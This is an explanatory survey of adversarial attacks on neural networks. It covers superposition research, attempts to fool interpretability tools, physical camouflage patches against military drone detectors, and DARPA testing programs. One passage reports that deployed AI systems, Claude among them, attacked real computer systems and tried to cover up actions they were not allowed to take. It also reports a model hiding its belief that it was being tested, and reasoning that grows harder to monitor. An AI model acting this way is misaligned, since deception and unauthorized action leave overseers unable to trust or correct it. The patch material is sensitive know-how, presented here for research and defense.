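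Good test results don't show that a network will work when conditions change or somebody chooses the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues' sphere network passed every random test, but a search using projected gradient descent (PGD) still found errors. Barez and colleagues list further problems with testing language models. Test questions leak into the training data, and high benchmark scores may reflect shortcuts. Some models also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good results hard to interpret.

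However, Barez and colleagues concede that the alternative is largely unproven. Many researchers assume that understanding how a model works internally makes it safer, but few have tested whether it does, or whether other methods would work just as well.

Testing could reveal a lot about the fire engine error without anyone examining the network's internals. An engineer who suspected the road could photograph 200 fire engines on wet streets and 200 on dry ones. If the network mislabeled 60 in the first group and 4 in the second, the wet road would be the most likely cause, and the engineer could later use the same photographs to check a repair. The hard part is thinking of the road in the first place, among all the other things in the picture. An attribution map can help here even if it is unreliable, because ruling out a wrong suggestion takes only another round of photographs.

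## What have researchers learned by looking inside networks that were fooled?

Comparisons of a network's activations with and without an attack suggest that attacks often succeed by changing many unrelated features slightly at once, and that this works because the network stores more features than it can represent separately. The evidence is strong for small artificial networks but weaker for real ones. If the explanation is right, the overlap between features could make a network both easier to fool and harder to understand.

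### How small pushes add up

Many researchers assume that a layer represents each feature, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction. Write h for the list of the layer's activations, vᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ for how strongly the image activates that feature. Then h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of vⱼ and adds up the products. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

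vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum covers every feature except j. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 if two directions are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The first term is what the network wants to know. The second is interference, a false reading that comes from other features.

A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. For example, the small image network ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes using a layer of 512 values, so its class directions can't all be at right angles. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from most images, and an absent feature adds nothing to the layer's values.

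Suppose fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the network ignores any reading of the target below 0.2. An ordinary image that activates one of the fifty at full strength, 1, adds only 0.1 to the reading, which the network ignores. An attacker instead raises all fifty by 0.05. Each adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the reading, so together they add 0.25, and the network detects a target feature that isn't in the image. The same arithmetic applied to the cat-and-dog classifier, with pixels in place of features. In a deep network, this error can also repeat, because false features in one layer become inputs to the next.

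### A network small enough to measure

Gorton and Lewis tested this explanation in August 2025 on a toy network that receives 100 features, compresses them into 20 values and outputs an estimate of the original 100. Nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real network, because nobody knows all of its features. In the toy network, researchers can use the weights to count the features it represents, then divide by 20 to get the number of features per dimension, a measure of its superposition.

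The researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data. If every feature is present in every input, the network uses no superposition, and as features become rarer it stores more of them. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Then they moved each input by 10% of the average input length and measured how much worse the network reconstructed it. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so the two features interfere little with each other.

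Rarer features also make the data different, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate superposition. In a second experiment, Gorton and Lewis kept the data the same but trained the networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. So in the toy network, more superposition makes attacks easier, and training against attacks reduces superposition. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

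### Sparse autoencoders and a real image classifier

To look for features in a real network, researchers often train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of one layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe the basic version. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

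z = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a direction that the SAE learns. Its training minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes every nonzero entry of z, so the SAE learns to describe each image with a few directions out of thousands. Ideally each direction is one feature of the original network, and a researcher can name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

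Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four versions of ResNet-18 for ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When all the SAEs could use the same number of features per input, those for the more robust networks reconstructed activations more accurately. Less overlap between features would have this effect, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

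Gorton and Lewis also counted the active SAE features on clean and attacked images. In the network's last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack works through many features at once. FGSM raised it only to 128, although it had a larger effect than PGD in the first layer. They infer that an attack with many steps, such as PGD, is better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. But unusual images might also activate extra features for reasons unrelated to interference, and a comparison with random noise of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

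The main gap is that Gorton and Lewis had no way to raise or lower superposition in the real network, ResNet-18. They could only change its robustness and measure an indirect sign of superposition. Their results therefore don't show whether changing superposition would change robustness, or how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Predicting an attack from the inside

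Stevinson and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by narrowing one layer of a network, which forces its features to overlap. They began with an artificial task in which each class has its own input values and the correct label is the class with the largest total. This let them recalculate the correct label after every attack and discard cases in which the attack had really changed the answer. Their network was linear, with fewer values in its middle layer than there were classes. If W is the matrix that leads into the middle layer, the most efficient change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

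Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions of the two classes. The attacker should thus change each input value according to how far its own direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions.

The changes that PGD found were very close to this prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is expected in a linear network, because PGD follows the gradient, and the gradient for this pair of classes has the same formula as the prediction. The more informative result came when the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then kept its class directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested, so an attacker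 could change the label only by changing the input in a way that also changed the correct answer.

The same experiments help explain why transfer is so uneven. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and compared how they arranged their features. When the features in the data occurred independently, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern governed which features occurred together, separately trained networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues had traced transfer to networks learning the same faint patterns from similar data. In this experiment, transfer also depended on whether the networks stored those patterns in similar arrangements.

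Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, a type of image network, trained on ordinary photographs. In one example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". The researchers predicted such side effects from the overlaps between the class directions in the last layer, then compared their predictions with the measured effects of successful attacks. The table shows how well the predictions matched the measured effects on CIFAR-10 as the researchers widened the layer just before the output. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

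| Dimensions before the output | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, but overlap in the last layer explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the study's measure would miss, may also contribute.

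Training can effectively narrow a layer even if nobody intends it. Penalizing large weights is a standard technique, and Stevinson and colleagues applied it with increasing strength to vision transformers whose last layer had 384 dimensions. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions that accounted for nearly all the variation in the layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Developers who use this penalty to improve accuracy on new images may therefore be increasing interference by accident.

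### When robust networks gain features

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska and colleagues reported in December 2025 that it doesn't. They measured each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation across many images, and calculated an effective number of features,

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

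Adversarial training increased the effective number of features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on the network's size. The smallest single-layer networks, with 8 hidden units, lost features on every handwritten-digit task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the last layers. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the last layers disappeared. They conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it loses some.

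This can be reconciled with Gorton and Lewis's result. Their ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of ten, which probably left it short of capacity. The feature count also doesn't show how features overlap, so a network could gain features while their overlap does less harm. Bereska and colleagues advise using their measure only to compare networks analyzed in the same way, because SAE settings change the totals. Some of their results also don't fit the pattern. For instance, a few networks had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class ones.

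In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) offers an explanation for the cases where features disappear. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while an ordinary network dropped none of them at the two levels where features were rarest. On this account, adversarial training makes the network stop representing features that an attacker can easily corrupt, and superposition falls because there are fewer features to store.

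But the experiment's design made that outcome almost certain. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length. By a rough calculation, that is five to eight times the size of a weak feature when it is present, so an attacker could erase or fake one, and weak features were of little use to the network. Elimadi also chose a range of rarity in which adversarial training was already known to remove more features than ordinary training. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the networks in which Bereska and colleagues saw features increase.

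### Do opacity and vulnerability share a cause?

Robust networks seem easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis cite work by Engstrom and others in which the units of adversarially trained networks corresponded much more clearly to things that people recognize. Bereska and colleagues list several techniques for making networks easier to interpret, such as smoothing their attribution maps or separating their features, that also made them harder to fool. Superposition would explain both findings, since overlapping features give an attacker many ways to fool the network and make single units respond to several unrelated things.

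But the two properties could go together for a simpler reason. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore non-robust features, many of which people can't see. The remaining features are the visible ones, which people would recognize more easily however the network stores them. Bereska and colleagues raise a similar possibility, because less superposition can't explain why a network that has gained features would become clearer. They add that perhaps only networks that lose features become clearer, but settling this would require a good measure of how interpretable a network is.

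Some transparent models are easy to fool. FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on nearly every digit, yet anyone can print that model's weights as a picture and see which pixels count toward a 3 and which toward a 7. The model has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, so removing superposition from a network would not remove this weakness.

In October 2026, Cammarata questioned in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* whether superposition explains why units are hard to read. Cammarata had helped establish that explanation, and works at Goodfire, where Gorton and Lewis did their study. Much of the early evidence for it came from InceptionV1, an image network in which one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, including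 those of flames and fox faces. When Cammarata changed the network's design but kept its size and training data the same, the share of readable units in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Two other studies from November 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what units add to a language model's output instead of what activates them, and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Cammarata's own group, found that units can be described concisely and that their activations are predictable.

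Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete account of what a unit does, because it may play a different role in combination with others. The objection to the standard matters particularly for adversarial examples because Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how far one counts weak activations, and an attack like the one on fifty features works entirely through weak activations. A unit could have one clear meaning whenever it is strongly active and still pass on an attacker's small changes. Running PGD on both the old and the redesigned InceptionV1 would directly test whether the readable version is harder to fool. If it were just as easy to fool, opacity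 and vulnerability would be largely separate problems.

### Can an attacker fool the tools too?

An SAE feature is computed from the same activations that an attack changes, so the interference sum applies to it too. Fifty small pushes can activate an SAE's wheel feature on a picture without a wheel, and pushes in the opposite direction can suppress the feature on a picture with one. Anyone with the weights of both the network and the SAE can compute the feature's gradient with respect to the pixels and run PGD on it, much as Ghorbani and colleagues did with attribution maps and Carlini and Wagner did with detectors.

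An attack can change which features the sparse autoencoder detects even when it isn't designed to. Gorton and Lewis used PGD to target only the label, yet an average attacked image had 351 active features in the last stage, and at least 225 of them had not been active on the clean image. An investigator reading that list would find more by-products of the attack than features of the original picture. The large increase in active features could serve as a warning sign, but an attacker who knew about the check could look for a change that fools the network while activating fewer features.

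SAEs can also mislead researchers when there is no attack. A larger SAE may split one feature into several, and Bereska and colleagues warn that some SAE features play no part in the network's computation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post surveying the field, reports that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model. A feature that researchers had labeled "God" responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

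### How far the tools reach now

Two leading laboratories have scaled back the goal of explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six others, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had tried to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

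One reason is that language models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outputs may therefore reveal less in future, making it more urgent to read activations. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory. For example, they have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, and what in its situation led to the decision.

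For such investigations, Anthropic has tools that translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The activation is harder to rebuild if the description leaves out important information, so training favors informative descriptions. In the researchers' tests, the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. However, training doesn't directly reward them for being true or readable.

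Anthropic researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked their findings with independent methods. By December 2026, Anthropic was monitoring deployed models with systems based on such translation tools. Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

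## Do these attacks work on military sensors and targets in the field?

An enemy who wants to hide a truck from a drone can rarely edit the drone's image files, so the attack has to be on or near the truck. Researchers have made such attacks work on real cars and people, but mostly at short range and with a copy of the detector they were attacking. Success rates fall quickly as distance and viewing angle increase, and they vary widely between models.

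### From a file to an object

The best-known physical demonstrations did not involve weapons. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), reprinted from The Economist, describes a plastic turtle from MIT that a computer labeled a rifle in 2017 because of the pattern on its shell. In another project, stickers on a road made a Tesla's driving software steer toward the oncoming lane.

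Changing every pixel slightly, as PGD does, is impractical on a real object, so attackers use adversarial patches, which cover a limited area. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett et al., 2022) explains that the colors inside that area don't have to stay close to the originals. But the attacker no longer controls what happens between the patch and the model.

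An adversarial patch loses detail when seen from a distance. In the simulations in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), a typical image pixel covers 5.6 centimeters, so a decal 2 meters wide is only about 36 pixels across. The decal's design has 256 dots in each direction, so each pixel blends a block of dots about seven wide and seven high. Viewing angle shrinks the patch further, and on a flat roof seen from 70 degrees off vertical, it appears only a third as long as it does from directly above. Sun and shade change the patch's colors, and a printer can't reproduce all the colors in the design.

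Motion gives the defender more chances to detect a target. If a patch hides a truck in 80% of frames, a 25-frame-per-second camera still gives the detector about five usable views every second. The attacker also seldom has the opponent's model, and so must rely on a pattern made with another model transferring to it. A pattern that has to work under all these conditions is usually weaker in any one of them than a pattern made for that condition alone.

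### Printed patches on real cars

A drone that searches for vehicles needs an object detector, which draws boxes around parts of an image and scores how likely each box is to contain an object. The detector reports the boxes that score above a threshold. An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle tries to push its score below that threshold.

In 2020, den Hollander and colleagues designed patches to hide aircraft from a detector in images taken from above. They tested the patches only in image files, and Shrestha and colleagues report that the effect weakened with distance. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed their patches in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They had full access to the car detector and used pictures of a side street and a car park to optimize separate patches for each place. They then put the patches on the roofs of three cars, or on the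 ground around them, and filmed the cars from above. The table compares how far the patches lowered the cars' scores in simulation and in the field.

| Scene and position | Optimized patch, simulation | Random pattern, simulation | Optimized patch, real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25% to 79% |

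The roof patches in the side street worked about as well when printed as they did in simulation, but the other two results were much less dependable. In the car park, the score fell by 79% for a blue car in the shade but by only 25% for a white car in the sun. If both cars normally scored 0.9 and the threshold was 0.5, the blue car's score would fall to 0.19 and the white car's to 0.68, so the detector would miss only the blue car. Du and colleagues also didn't film cars with random printed patterns, so we don't know how much of the drop in the field came from simply covering part of the roof.

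In June 2026, Woo and Lee studied this attack again in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their simulations are new, but their field results are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they credit in the caption. The two papers therefore provide only one field test, with cameras about 40 meters above the street and 60 meters above the car park. Woo and Lee suggest that patches around a car lose their effect because they depend on the car's exact position, while a roof patch moves with the car.

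Their simulations measured average precision, which combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. An optimized patch on the roof reduced it from 56% to 6%. A random pattern in the same place reduced it to 20%, so covering the roof, even without optimizing the pattern, accounted for roughly 36 of the 50 points lost.

### Printer colors, height and angle

To find out how much printing limits an attacker, Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colors. On average, the printed colors were about 46% less vivid than requested. The researchers then optimized two roof decals with identical settings, except that one could use a standard set of digital colors and the other only colors the printer had produced. They tested both decals against eleven models in a simulated city, on a box truck and two pickups that they hadn't used during optimization.

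Limiting the decal to printable colors weakened the attack surprisingly little. Over three runs, the printable decal was clearly stronger than the unrestricted one against three of the six standard segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. It was clearly weaker against two of the four object detectors. Shrestha and colleagues tested two possible explanations, that duller colors or fewer colors make a decal work better, but their results supported neither.

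Neither decal hid many vehicles from the detectors. In the main comparison, the optimized decals hid between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles that each detector had found without them, while an ordinary decal of the same size hid between 1.1% and 4.9%. The optimized pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points, even though Shrestha and colleagues had full access to one of the four detectors. For the segmentation models, the gain ranged from about 1 point to almost 60. An attack success rate can therefore be badly misleading without a comparison to an ordinary pattern, and field tests such as the one in the car park lack that comparison.

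The printable decal's success varied greatly with height. The table shows its results against a segmentation model that the attackers had full access to, with the camera pointing almost straight down.

| Camera height | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% |

Across all heights, the success rate was 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, 7.4% at 30 to 40 degrees, and zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%. These heights apply to a wide-angle camera. A zoom lens would show the pattern in more detail from the same height, but also the truck.

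Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. None of the 21 attacks in the simulated range succeeded. With so few photographs, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% simulated rate they compare it with. If the true rate were 12.1% and the photographs were independent, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that simulation exaggerates the threat, and it provides little evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

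### Infrared patches

Many military cameras record heat instead of visible light. To fool a detector that uses one, a patch has to change how much heat radiation the camera receives from the target. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests such patches on people and presents the method as a form of military camouflage. Most of the team works at China's National University of Defense Technology.

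In simulation, the patch hid 81% of the people in a public collection of thermal images and 96% of those in the researchers' own collection. The researchers then made fixed patches and a 24-cell panel that can switch between patterns electrically. They designed some patterns for open country and others for cities, and tested each in both settings.

| Patch | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
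| Fixed, general pattern | 94.5% | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Fixed, open-country pattern | 93.3% | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Fixed, city pattern | 93.7% | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable, open-country pattern | not given | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable, city pattern | not given | 68.6% | 56.3% |

These rates are much higher than those for the aerial decals, but Chen and colleagues measured most of them from only 2 to 8 meters away. They also tested beyond 15 meters and describe a similar pattern of results, but give no success rates. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for the switchable patches, but the device itself reached 82.4% in open country and 56.3% in the city. Switching helps because the wrong pattern works much less well in a city, but the wearer or the device has to recognize the surroundings and choose the right pattern.

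The pattern's success also depended heavily on the detector. Chen and colleagues designed it against YOLOv5. In simulation, it hid 86% of people from another detector, RetinaNet, but only 24% from YOLOv8, a later member of the YOLO family. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the other side uses can't tell which result to expect.

### RAND's case for ordinary concealment

RAND, a US research institute, examined the danger these attacks pose to the US Department of Defense. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) concludes that many attacks meant to hide objects are infeasible in military operations because they require too much knowledge of the target model and depend on impractical ways of reaching it. It also finds that established methods of concealment are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.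 The full RAND report criticizes research that proposes new attacks without considering whether anyone could carry them out.

There is a strong argument for ordinary concealment over adversarial patches. A truck inside a barn is hidden from every camera-based detector and from human operators, and its driver doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. A patch works on some models at best, and it may draw a person's attention to the truck. But a truck can't make deliveries while it is hidden in a barn, so patches and paint are most attractive for vehicles that have to keep moving.

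Later experiments mostly support RAND's view of attacks from the ground on aerial detectors. The best field results come from Du and colleagues, who had the detector and pictures of the scene, and in the 2026 simulations, success collapsed within a few tens of meters. Shrestha and colleagues report that Hartnett and colleagues, testing printed patches, also found the attack substantially harder on overhead detectors than under the conditions studied before. Hartnett also worked on the RAND report, so this is not independent support. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker with access to the computers around a model can often do more with ordinary hacking than with an adversarial example.

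The claim that attackers need too much knowledge is less convincing now, because anyone can download a leading open detector and design a pattern against it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, did this with one version of YOLOv10. The researchers optimized patterns using only the colors of existing camouflage designs, then covered the clothes of computer-generated people with them. Across detectors from four generations of YOLO, these patterns lowered average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a mean of 0.37 compared with random patterns in the same colors. The drop ranged from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the model.

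This was a simulation, and all the detectors belong to one family and were trained on the same public photo dataset. Changing the colors largely removed the effect, so fading or mud might do the same to a real uniform. But if an army builds its detector from a public model, its opponents can test attacks on a similar one. The attacks on commercial models in 2026 also succeeded without access to the weights, although those attackers edited image files and didn't have to deal with distance or weather. Armed forces publish little about which models they use, so outsiders can't judge how well these attacks would transfer to them. An enemy could find out by capturing a drone, and Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend that the department study how leaks about its models would help attackers.

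RAND's conclusion also covers only attempts to hide things, not patterns that make a detector report a target where there is none. Such patterns could waste an opponent's weapons or endanger bystanders.

### Defenses against patches

A patch covers only one area of an image, so a defender can try to find it and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) retested eleven defenses, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. The table gives results for five of the defenses on patches meant to hide pedestrians. "Average" is the mean average precision over eleven detectors, and "worst" is the lowest score in any of the tests.

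| Defense | How it looks for patches | Average | Worst | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | | |
| NutNet | Areas that a generative model finds unusual | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Segmentation of the image | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Areas with abrupt changes in brightness | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
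| DIFFender | A diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

All five defenses helped on average, but two of them are far too slow for live video. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detector best, letting the fewest attacks succeed even though it was only average at locating patches.

The designers of these patches had not accounted for the defenses. Zheng and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind, and got past existing defenses to a substantial degree. Defenses built on complex or randomized models held up relatively well, as did those that look for properties common to all patches. The randomized models may be weaker than they appear, because random noise has often masked gradients without removing the weakness. Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, were also hard to remove. Zheng and colleagues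 attribute this to the defenses' training data, which lacked similar patches. Adding more varied patches improved average precision by about 15 points.

They also printed 30 types of patch and photographed them from 3, 6 and 9 meters. The attacks weakened with distance, as in the aerial studies, and the defenses did worst when the patch faced the camera. No comparable test exists at the distances from which a drone looks for vehicles. Two of the eleven defenses come with proofs of robustness, but such proofs assume a maximum size and number of patches, and a truck painted from end to end would exceed any reasonable limit.

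### Do several sensors help?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend combining different types of sensor, as well as images taken at different resolutions and rates. Using different sensors can help against paint because paint changes reflected light but may barely affect heat. The Ukrainian site Defence Express, which Aktuálně.cz quotes in *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry*, notes that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice a truck's painted stripes.

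How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an attack hides a truck from an ordinary camera half of the time and from a thermal camera half of the time, independently. If the system reports a truck when either camera detects one, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. If the system requires both cameras to detect the truck, the attack succeeds 75% of the time, which is worse than with one camera. Accepting a detection from either camera protects better against hiding, but it also passes on the false alarms of both cameras, including any that an attacker causes on purpose.

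Attackers can also design one patch to fool both sensors. Chen and colleagues describe several such attempts and tested one on thermal images, where it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 81% for their own infrared patch. They were comparing a rival method with their own, but the lower rate is plausible because a patch that has to fool two sensors must meet more requirements. Using several sensors therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. It also adds cost and weight, which matters for drones that armies buy in large numbers and expect to lose.

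### Stripes and tires in Ukraine

As of December 2026, no adversarial example has been publicly confirmed to work on a battlefield, though an army that had one would have good reason to keep it secret. The nearest candidates are Russian. In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* consider the stripes an attempt to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Russia had earlier put old tires on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings.

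A striped truck would count as an adversarial example if it fooled a detector, since a person can still see that it is a truck. But nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks, and there is no sign that anyone computed the stripes against a particular model. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look unlike the images the software learned from. This deliberate distribution shift requires no knowledge of the opponent's model, so it is far more practical than an optimized patch, but the painter has no way of knowing whether it works.

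Defence Express expects the stripes to have little effect because a human operator usually makes the final decision. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government program for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes strikes. Human approval helps prevent strikes on the wrong object but does less to catch targets that the software misses. With the American-made Hornet drone, an operator reportedly picks a target that AI may have flagged, and one person could oversee several drones at once. An operator who relies on those flags may never look at a truck that the software missed.

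Any advantage is likely to be brief. Humphreys estimates that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and force another round of retraining. Pictures of a truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes have already appeared.

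## How do armed forces test AI for this weakness, and tell an attack from a malfunction?

If a drone's software misses a truck painted with stripes, neither the drone's owner nor the person who painted the truck knows whether the stripes caused the miss. Armed forces can prepare by attacking their own systems before an enemy does, and by keeping enough evidence to investigate the failures that still happen. Most of the public information about both practices comes from the United States.

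### From defenses to whole vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency for new technology, first tried to improve defenses through a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often measured robustness in ways that had little to do with security. DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable, defenses against broad categories of attack, and tests that use realistic scenarios.

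GARD's most lasting products are probably its testing tools. Armory is a software platform for running repeatable, large-scale tests of defenses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers evaluate and defend their own models, and the APRICOT dataset helps researchers measure how well physical patches work on object detectors. Google contributed a set of practice defenses, or "test dummies", each representing a common idea. These probably come from the same self-study course as the simplified defenses in AutoAdvExBench.

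In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA announced that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Turek called GARD's defenses state of the art, which only compares them with other defenses. The testing tools, like AutoAttack, can't replace an attack designed for a particular defense.

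DARPA announced a second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), on January 29, 2025, as Sherman reports in *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (2025). DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested attacks under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The risks to systems in the field therefore "remain largely unknown".

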